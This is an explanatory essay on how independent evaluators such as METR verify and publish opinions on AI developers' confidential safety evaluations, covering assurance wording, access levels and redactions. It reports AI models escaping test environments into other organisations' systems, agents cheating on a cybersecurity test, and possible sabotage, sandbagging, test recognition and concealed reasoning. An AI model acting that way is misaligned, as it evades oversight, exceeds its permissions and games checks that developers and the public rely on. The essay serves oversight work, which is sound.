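# Public verifier opinions on AI evaluations whose details stay confidential

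## What an external checker knows and what it can publish

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before and after release and make public claims based on the results, such as that a model gives little help to someone planning a biological attack or is unlikely to sabotage its users' work. Outside organisations check some of these claims. This often requires internal documents, test logs and conversations with staff, which confidentiality agreements prevent the organisations from publishing. The public then gets a conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

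The developer builds the model and makes the claim. The verifier, an outside person or body, checks the claim and reports on it. The outside reader, perhaps an insurer, a business customer or a legislator, has only the verifier's report and whatever the developer chose to release.

### What each party sees

A case from 2025 shows how the knowledge divides. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had written a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates such models, checked the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes an account of what Anthropic handed over, and part of it comes down to this:

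| Material | What METR had | What readers had |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report | The full text | The text with each cut marked in place |
| A checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm | Questions and answers | The questions, and part of one answer |
| The growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) behind Opus 4 | Anthropic's estimate and some of the method | The fact that METR had received an estimate |
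| Interviews to test the checklist answers | One conversation with an employee | METR's remark that it noticed no substantial inconsistencies |

METR could not directly verify the compute estimate. To catch misstatements, it had wanted to interview several employees who had not seen their employer's checklist answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time of writing.

Anthropic also did not know everything about its own model. It first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave incriminating reasoning out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outside check can therefore improve a developer's claim even when readers see little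 of the exchange.

### Why the evidence stays confidential

Some of the material could help someone cause harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invited biology experts to try their own scenarios from start to finish on a version of its model that answers any request, including harmful ones. A full transcript of a successful session would be close to a set of instructions, and publishing it would do the damage the test was meant to measure.

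Trade secrets are another reason to withhold details. Anthropic's cuts to its 2025 report removed technical detail on how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how they differ across generations, and how far its internal research had got. METR accepted those cuts as reasonable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) again names compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company also keeps its models' architecture from outside evaluators, because they may also work for other AI companies and could leak it.

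An external checker may also learn security details, such as how a company guards and monitors its models and where the weak points are. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists to sort the risks of outside access into seven categories, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and accidental exposure. They found that these risks are poorly mapped, so developers restrict access out of caution and evaluators lack information they need. Developers have some reason to worry. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts information internally into six levels of confidentiality, from public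 to internally siloed.

These reasons should not carry equal weight with a reader. Withholding a weapons recipe or a security hole protects the public as well as the company, but withholding a training method mainly protects the company, and a reader may need that method to judge the risk. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings who said this overlap leads to disputes and redactions.

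Contracts can also make more information confidential than any of the three reasons would. In the sample clauses that OpenAI published in November 2025, "Confidential Information" includes the outside party's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. Under such clauses, a verifier's findings are confidential from the start, and the verifier needs written approval to publish them. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names three reports that outside organisations published after this review, including one by METR on GPT-5. Still, readers who see only the published reports can't tell what, if anything, was withheld.

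### The vocabulary, from an ordinary audit

Auditors of company accounts have long worked with evidence the public can't see, and their terms fit the AI case well enough to borrow. Suppose a retailer reports that it held stock worth $50 million at the end of December. That statement is a *claim*, and the accounting standards used to judge it, which cover how to value unsold goods, are the *criteria*. The auditor visits warehouses, counts boxes, compares invoices and questions the finance staff, and records all of it in working papers. This evidence, with the reasoning that connects it to a conclusion, is the *basis*. The *opinion* is the auditor's stated conclusion on whether the accounts, stock included, meet the standards. It may be clean, or the auditor may modify it to express a reservation. Shareholders read the opinion in the auditor's report, but the working papers stay in the auditor's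 files. An *attestation* is any engagement in which a verifier gives an opinion on someone else's claim.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for something similar for AI. Independent experts would get deep access to non-public information, verify developers' safety and security claims, and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. They note that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms.

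The comparison with financial audits is weaker on criteria. A shareholder who never sees the working papers can at least look up the accounting standards, which apply to other companies too. AI evaluation has no equivalent standards, so the reader of an opinion may see neither the evidence nor the criteria used to judge it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that without technical standards for testing capabilities, assessors design their work differently and their results are hard to compare.

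### Testing, reviewing and attesting

People use "third-party evaluation" for several activities that support quite different conclusions.

A verifier can run its own tests, choosing the tasks and reporting how the model did. METR does this when it measures how long a task a model can complete, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a test of practical virology knowledge that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The verifier knows the evidence behind its opinion first-hand because it produced most of it. But it may not know whether it had the same model, tools and settings that the developer has internally, so it still relies on what the developer tells it.

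The verifier can instead review the developer's written evidence and reasoning for gaps. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, because few organisations outside the big laboratories could have repeated the experiments. A review can cover things that outside tests don't, such as how training went, but it is limited by the evidence the developer supplies and the questions the verifier thinks to ask.

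In an attestation, the verifier checks a stated claim against fixed criteria and reports whether it holds, as the auditor does in the retailer example. Attestation demands the most precision, because a claim such as "the risk is low" gives a verifier little to check.

(The Frontier Model Forum divides the field differently. It groups reviews with the re-running of a developer's tests, under the heading of confirmation, and adds a category for outsiders who simply lend a developer expertise or extra hands. Work of that last sort need not produce any opinion for the public.)

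Most outside assessments of AI still use only public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When verifiers publish opinions based on confidential material, reviews seem to be the most common form, followed closely by tests, and full attestation is rare. METR's list of updates from October 2025 to early November 2026 has six reviews of a developer's reports or methods, five of them about Anthropic's, and four exercises in which METR's own staff tested models or monitoring systems. This count is only a rough guide, because it covers one organisation and the list omits some of its work.

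METR describes its 2025 document as an "external review" that recaps Anthropic's case and gives "substantive feedback". For each major claim, METR asked whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself agreed. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. One remaining significant issue was that the model, Opus 4, might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning this in its reasoning, which would make Anthropic's tests of its behaviour less informative. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

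That agreement is useful, but METR was agreeing with an argument and did not set out to build its own case for or against the model's safety. It did so on a wider question in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The 2025 review does contain a small attestation. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked where it cut text, so that readers could be confident that no other passages were affected. This claim was easier to check than most claims about a model's safety because it was narrow, its answer was yes or no, and METR could compare the two texts line by line.

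### Why demand grew in 2026

External verification of AI evaluations was a specialist subject until the summer of 2026. That summer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Both companies were testing their own models at the time. These incidents made it harder to argue that a developer's account of its own safety was enough.

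On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay's central commitment, which is to give a team of embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and their training. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board.

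Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This is close to an attestation, with the company's own intentions as the criteria. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories named no common auditor or method, though they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The auditor reports to the board committee. None of the four layers provides for publication, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and leave outside readers no better informed.

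What readers learn depends on the terms each company negotiates. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, for example, is in the first of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish.

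OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge, because the engagements are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This objection looks right on the published terms, at least for this first phase. Transluce is also not allowed to tell the public about results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

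In Apollo's part of the work, six people will spend four months examining four stated claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the point independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it. (Attestation usually means a statement by the checker, not the developer.) If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

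So the new arrangements ask verifiers for opinions on stated claims, based on evidence that readers will mostly never see. Of the kinds of work verifiers do, this one has the fewest published examples in AI. Verifiers have to describe the basis for their opinions accurately without revealing anything that must stay confidential, and readers have to decide how much to trust those opinions.

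## Stating the claim, the criteria, the date and the level of assurance

A verifier's published opinion can state the model, the dates, the criteria and any access the developer refused without revealing test items or other confidential evidence.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests its model on a hazardous proxy task, meaning a task that stands in for a dangerous activity and is sensitive enough to keep secret. The developer reports that the model completed the task in 20 of 400 runs, or 5%, which is below the developer's threshold of 10%. An outside verifier has seen the task and the run logs, and must now write a short opinion that the public can read.

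### What the statement contains

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has a standard for accountants' opinions on matters other than past financial accounts, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). It requires a written report that gives a conclusion, conveys its level of assurance and describes its basis. ICAEW (2018), a professional body for accountants, explains that the title must identify the document as an independent assurance report so that nobody mistakes it for consultancy. An AI verifier can use this format without claiming to follow the standard. Making that claim requires more, because the IAASB presumes that the people involved are bound by a code of ethics, and their firm by quality-control rules, at least as demanding as those for accountants.

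Brundage and colleagues propose similar contents for an AI audit report: the scope, what the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. The company's board would get all of this, while the public would get a standardised summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions, which seems too little for readers who can't see the rest. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations, adds the auditor's identity, the resources it could use and how others reviewed its work. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on a Canadian government site, also includes conflicts of interest and statistical uncertainty.

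The opinion states the exact claim first, preferably in the developer's own words, because a verifier may accept one claim and doubt another. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR graded 15 claims separately. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore misreport METR's view of the second claim.

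Under the IAASB's definition, a misstatement can also be an omission. Anthropic reported that none of 16 surveyed employees believed Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers only after someone followed up. The final count of zero was accurate, but METR thought it somewhat overstated the result. In the invented case, the developer might have run the test 600 times and reported the best 400. The statement should therefore specify whether the 400 runs were the only ones.

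Identifying what the developer tested takes more than the model's name. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends also reporting the safeguards, the tools, the budget and the "harness" (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps). It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the budget, to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. If the 400 runs used a small budget, 5% is a lower bound on what the model can do, and readers can notice this only if the statement gives the budget.

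The criteria here are the 10% threshold and the rules for scoring a run as complete. The verifier can confirm that 5% is below 10% without judging whether 10% is a sensible limit. At a 5% success rate, someone who can retry the task 20 times has about a 64% chance of at least one success, if the runs are independent. OpenAI also notes that low success rates can matter when attempts are easy to repeat. The statement should therefore include who set the threshold and whether the verifier assessed it.

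Chance also affects the count. ISED wants evaluators to report a confidence interval for almost every evaluation, meaning the range of scores to expect if someone repeated it with similar questions. In its example, a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The same kind of calculation for 20 successes in 400 runs gives roughly 3.3% to 7.6%, which is well below the threshold. But all 400 runs used one task, so the interval reflects only chance variation between repeat runs, and the model might do much better on a different task that is just as dangerous.

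The statement should give the dates of the tests and of the verifier's own work, which may be months apart. METR put its assessment window, February 16 to March 16, 2026, at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report*. The statement should also describe what the verifier did. A verifier who only read the developer's summary can reach the same favourable conclusion as one who rescored every log, but readers should trust the second verifier's conclusion much more.

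Brundage and colleagues argue that a verifier's payment should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, since the verifier may still hope for more work from the same client. Independence rules in other fields often treat a client as a concern once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier AI developers that verifiers may struggle to stay under such a limit, which is a good reason to publish the client's share of the verifier's fees. A named person should also sign the opinion. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves the results.

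### "In our opinion" and "nothing has come to our attention"

The IAASB distinguishes two levels of assurance by how much *engagement risk* remains. This is the risk that the verifier reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the claim is materially misstated. For *reasonable assurance*, the verifier reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and states its conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects." For *limited assurance*, the verifier does less work, accepts a higher risk and states its conclusion negatively: "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is materially misstated."

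With 20 successes reported in 400 runs, a miscount of one run would not be material, because 21 successes is still far below the 10% threshold. But if the developer had wrongly scored another 20 successes as failures, the true count would be 40, or exactly 10%, and the claim to be below the threshold would be false.

If the verifier checks 20 of the 380 supposed failures at random, it has about a 33% chance of missing all 20 wrongly scored runs. In that case, it could truthfully write "nothing has come to our attention" even though the claim is false. If it checks 100 logs, the chance of missing them all falls to about 0.2%. If it rescores all 380, the remaining risks are its own mistakes, missing logs and fabricated logs.

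For limited assurance, the IAASB asks for enough work to raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". That is a low threshold, and the standard wording gives a lay reader little sense of how thorough the verifier's work was.

Readers could mistake the weaker wording for the stronger. "In our opinion" gives more assurance, but it sounds like a hedge. "Nothing has come to our attention" sounds like the result of a long search, and a press release can shorten it to "auditors found no problems", yet a verifier who barely looked can write it truthfully. One document may contain both. According to Finance Director Europe, the IAASB's sample reports for its newer sustainability standard include one that combines limited and reasonable assurance in a single engagement.

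ICAEW suggests putting the level of assurance in the title, although the standard does not require it. AI verifiers should do this, and should put the amount of work next to the conclusion so that anyone quoting the conclusion is likely to see how much was checked. "We checked 20 of 400 logs and found no errors" is harder to misread than the official wording.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines more of the company.

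| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | Achievable now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | That the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and that the samples are representative | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
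| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Almost nothing, even if the company tries hard to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor queries the model, reads some internal documents and interviews a few key staff. This can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but not deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one in use. This exposes sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a sophisticated fraud could still go undetected. AAL-3 would require full access to the models and authority to examine any decision. AAL-4 borrows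 from arms control, with unannounced inspections, checks on the computing hardware and several audit teams chosen independently of each other.

The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. By their timetable, AAL-2 should be possible by now. METR's placement at Anthropic and Apollo's four months at OpenAI provide some of what AAL-2 calls for, such as long access and conversations with staff, but the companies have not published the details needed to tell whether either meets that level. AAL-3 and AAL-4 remain research projects. The dates given for them assumed large investments starting early in 2026, so they may well slip.

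The scale is awkward for short statements because it combines how sure the auditor is with how much of the company the auditor examined. A verifier who rescores all 400 logs can be very sure of the count, yet a three-week job on one system would still be AAL-1. The scale also shares the word "limited" with limited assurance, which makes this worse. For a narrow claim, it seems clearer to give reasonable or limited assurance on the claim itself and say plainly what the verifier took on trust, including any assumption that the logs were genuine.

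A verifier who offers reasonable assurance can't simply assume that the logs are genuine, because the IAASB's definition of a misstatement includes intentional ones. The verifier could address the risk of faked logs by repeating a good number of the runs itself.

### Disclosing access and publication limits

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, has a standard called AEF-1 for how outside evaluators should work. It covers who the evaluator is, the scope of the work, and the limits on access and publication. The standard describes itself as a set of "minimum operating conditions", as quoted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

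SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard. For each evaluation, it discloses which model configurations it could use and for how long. If it thinks its access was too limited to assess something relevant, it says so in its public report and describes how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. It also discloses who funded the work, or that nobody did. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

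AEF-1 requires "sufficient" technical access for whatever the evaluator is assessing. Charnock and colleagues object that neither AEF-1 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies when a given kind of access is necessary. Practice varies a lot. They note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A proposed common shorthand defines three access levels. At AL1, the evaluator can only query the model and read its answers, and gets minimal information about how the developer built it. At AL2, it also sees some of the model's internals and gets substantial information. At AL3, it has full access to the internals, including the ability to retrain the model, and gets comprehensive information. These labels describe what a verifier received, not how sure it is of its conclusion. Because "AL2" is easily confused with "AAL-2",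 a statement that uses either should spell it out.

The statement should include publication limits because they affect which opinions reach the public. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication. It also said that it had reworded one minor issue at the publication stage to reveal less about changes in training, and that this did not affect its main conclusions. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if the review never appeared. Without that permission, a veto could suppress unfavourable reviews without outsiders knowing, and readers would have reason to discount the favourable ones.

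### When an opinion lapses

A financial audit covers a fixed past period, but readers of an opinion on an AI model usually care about the model they are using today, and the developer may have changed its instructions, filters or tools since the tests. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They want each certification to list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model, and to define which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the certification would be downgraded until the auditor has reviewed the change. A fixed end date is a simpler alternative. They admit that there is no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should count.

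The document under review can change within weeks, as Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 did while METR was reviewing it. Anthropic sent METR a draft on February 11, 2026, received METR's draft review on February 25, and produced a revised report on March 3. METR then published a review of each version. The later review reaches the same overall conclusion but drops two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that the two sides had already settled privately. One of the dropped issues was that Anthropic should state more clearly, ideally in testable form, which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

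METR (2026) recommended that readers use the February review because it covers the report as METR first received it. But METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version. Readers who have the updated report and only the February review will find complaints about problems that Anthropic has since addressed, while those who have only the March review may think the original report was better than it was. Each review has an appendix listing the differences, which largely solves the problem for readers who consult it. METR also promised another review if the public version changed in ways that materially affected its opinions.

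METR (2026) used the same arrangement in May for Anthropic's section on the risks of automating AI research. One review covered the report as of April 27, and the other covered changes that METR anticipated. The second opinion was therefore conditional, and METR again promised an update if the published text differed materially. METR adds in a footnote to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report and the review apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and therefore not to Claude Mythos Preview. A reader who missed the footnote could easily have applied the opinion to a stronger model.

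Some conditions concern the world outside the developer. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report listed assumptions that had to hold for its assessment to extend to later models. METR mostly agreed with the list but saw one significant omission, and wanted Anthropic to add the assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Another company might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model better opportunities for sabotage. That assumption could fail without any change to the model. METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A serious incident would therefore be a reason to reopen the opinion, even if the model and its settings stayed the same.

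Outside readers usually can't tell when a condition has failed. The verifier may not know either, if its access ended when the work did. The contract should therefore require the developer to tell the verifier about relevant changes, and let the verifier announce that an opinion has lapsed without having to explain the confidential details. SecureBio already publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its mind, a practice it adds to AEF-1.

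### A model statement

Here is how a verifier might report on the 400 runs. The companies are invented, and the verifier has done enough work to give reasonable assurance.

> Independent reasonable assurance report
>
> Larkfield AI states that Larkfield-2 (build 2.1, safeguards off) completed a hazardous proxy task in 20 of 400 runs (5%) between 1 and 12 September 2026, below its threshold of 10%. We judged this claim against Larkfield's scoring rules and threshold. We did not assess whether either is adequate.
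>
> We received the task, the test build and all 400 logs, which remain confidential. Larkfield refused us its training records. We rescored every log, confirmed that Larkfield reported every run, and repeated 200 runs with consistent results. Larkfield paid us a fixed fee and could request redactions but not block publication.
>
> In our opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects.
>
> This opinion lapses on 31 March 2027, or sooner if Larkfield changes the model or its tools, or if we learn of an error in the tests. We will announce any lapse.
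>
> [Name], for Ostrey Assurance, 5 October 2026

The refusal to share the training records matters little here, because Larkfield claims only that the model succeeded in 20 runs and that this is below its threshold. The records would matter much more if Larkfield had claimed that the model *cannot* do better than 5%. They might show that the model had learned to recognise tests and deliberately underperform, so a verifier without them would find it much harder to sign the opinion.

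## Deciding what is withheld and reporting on the redactions

The Larkfield opinion covered one narrow claim, so the verifier could state almost everything that mattered without revealing the secret task. A full safety report is harder to publish because sensitive details appear throughout its argument. The developer will cut some of them, and readers need to know whether anything removed would change their minds.

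The developer may cut passages from its own report or the verifier's, or tell the verifier something in private that appears in neither. A *redaction statement*, in which the verifier tells the public what the developer withheld and whether it mattered, should cover all of these.

### Sorting the material

The developer should start by listing each item it wants to withhold, with a reason, and the verifier should check that the reason fits. Suppose Larkfield now asks the same verifier to review a full safety report, and five items in it look sensitive:

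| Item | Reason to withhold | Who gets the full text | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the hazardous task | Public safety | Verifier, regulator's specialists | The type of danger the task stands in for |
| A gap in how Larkfield monitors the model | Security, until Larkfield fixes it | Verifier, board, regulator | The fact that there is a gap, and how serious the verifier thinks it is |
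| Method for filtering training data | Trade secret | Verifier, board, regulator | What the filter should remove, and whether the verifier saw evidence that it works |
| Names of staff the verifier interviewed | Privacy | Verifier | How many people, and their roles |
| A failed safety test | None | Everyone | The result |

A developer should not withhold a failed test result to avoid embarrassment. But the result may appear in the same paragraph as a trade secret, and cutting the whole paragraph removes both. The verifier should therefore review the redactions sentence by sentence.

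Some reasons for withholding details are also temporary. Unlike a weapons recipe, which stays dangerous, the monitoring gap stops being sensitive once Larkfield has closed it. The developer should review each cut made for a temporary reason on a set date.

The board should see nearly everything because it can order changes, but it has little need for the details of a dangerous experiment. A regulator needs to see enough to judge whether the public version is fair, which also gives it some check on the verifier.

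### Who has the last word

In March 2026, METR said it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions. At the time, Anthropic could still veto METR's reviews. By October, METR had this arrangement for its embedded work at Anthropic, and Reuters reported that evaluators in the middle access tier would get similar publication rights. METR had also recently proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

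A developer will usually insist on the final decision about whether to withhold a particular trade secret, since a leak would harm it. The verifier can accept this if it has the final decision on the redaction statement. Otherwise the developer could remove the sentence disclosing a redaction. The contract should also set a deadline for objections, so that the developer can't block publication by never finishing its review. The two sides could name an arbitrator in advance, with access to the full text, to settle disputes over important passages.

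### METR's four tests

METR's review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a verifier can judge a developer's cuts. METR had the full report, including five passages missing from the public version, and asked four questions about them:

- *Scope:* What kind of information did Anthropic cut, and how much?
- *Justification:* Does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
- *Balance:* Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
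- *Materiality:* Do any of the cuts bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic marked each of the five cuts with a footnote and attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR accepted this, although it noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was better described as commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth cut to public safety, and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security". This small correction helps because a reader who sees only "public safety" may picture instructions for a weapon, when part of the reason is to protect the company's own operations.

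On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. The one exception was some information in one passage, which Anthropic could have released with little downside. METR also found that the redacted information did not greatly influence its conclusions.

As METR worded it, the materiality test covers only disagreements, but hidden evidence can matter just as much when it persuades a verifier to agree. In its 2025 review, which used the same four tests, METR accepted that Anthropic's low-risk finding extended to Claude Opus 4.1 partly because of redacted information about how that model differed from Opus 4. A reader with only the public text could not have checked this.

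METR reported that two sets of cuts were material to its assessment: the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. It recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. Anthropic then disclosed that the compute estimate existed and added some details about the two Opus models. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the rest. A cut can be both justified and material, so the redaction statement should cover both whether the cuts were justified and whether they were material.

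A better materiality question would be whether the verifier would reach the same conclusion from the public text alone. METR came close to answering this in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Much of that evidence was public, so readers could see roughly why METR was confident.

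### Findings that changed in private

The four tests apply to passages that Anthropic cut from its report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers are not in the report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out each of these answers, even though they changed the review.

METR originally considered it a significant issue that the report gave too little information about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. METR downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic privately shared more about its automated scans of the tasks and its human review of the results. Readers learn that the scan failed on 4% of the tasks and that a basic human check found nothing more worrying about those, but they don't get the scan results.

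METR dropped a minor issue about why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic told METR enough about the cause to satisfy it. The cause remains private, so readers know that an explanation exists but cannot judge it.

Another minor issue was whether the model wrote down its reasoning when it decided to cheat. METR had wanted Anthropic to check this in records of the model attempting impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR removed the issue. Readers do get the answer in this case, but METR describes only a written reply from Anthropic and does not mention checking the records itself.

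A fourth issue shows a better way to handle such answers. Anthropic had left out the score on a test of whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. It had reported little confidence in the test because it had not drawn out the model's full ability. Anthropic privately confirmed to METR that the score was low, then added information to its revised report, and METR deleted the issue from its updated review. If a private answer is enough to remove a criticism, the developer should try to publish at least a summary of it.

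Private answers can also make a verifier more doubtful. Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide its actions, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

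A verifier may drop a criticism after private correspondence with the developer. This is a normal part of careful review, and a verifier that refused to change its mind would be less useful. But the developer chooses which answers to volunteer, and it has more reason to look for evidence that removes a criticism than for evidence that adds one. METR labels these cases "issue resolved by private correspondence", which at least lets readers find and count them. Readers would learn more if METR also stated the kind of evidence, because a verifier that read the underlying data has a much stronger reason to drop an issue than one that received an assurance by message.

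### From almost no redactions to most of the evidence

METR's later work varies widely in how much the developer cut:

| Subject and date | What the developer could do | What it did | Did withheld evidence matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Review the text for confidential information | Changed nothing in METR's review | Yes, for comparisons between models |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redact or veto | Had METR reword one minor issue | Not much |
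| AI agents inside four companies, May 2026 | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose | Withheld some evidence | Only where METR noted it |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Redact or veto | Redacted nothing in METR's review | METR's conclusions did not change |
| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | Yes, heavily |

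METR stated in a single sentence that, except where its report noted otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the four companies it assessed was important to the report's conclusions. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's posts, adds that METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control. A single sentence is enough if the report does note the exceptions, but it doesn't let readers compare how much each company withheld.

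The October review had no redactions, but this is weak evidence of openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes in wording and method. A verifier that sees less confidential material has less to redact, so the number of redactions means little unless readers know how much access the verifier had.

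The November assessment involved far more access and far more redactions. For about 11 weeks METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that much of the speed-up came from AI itself.

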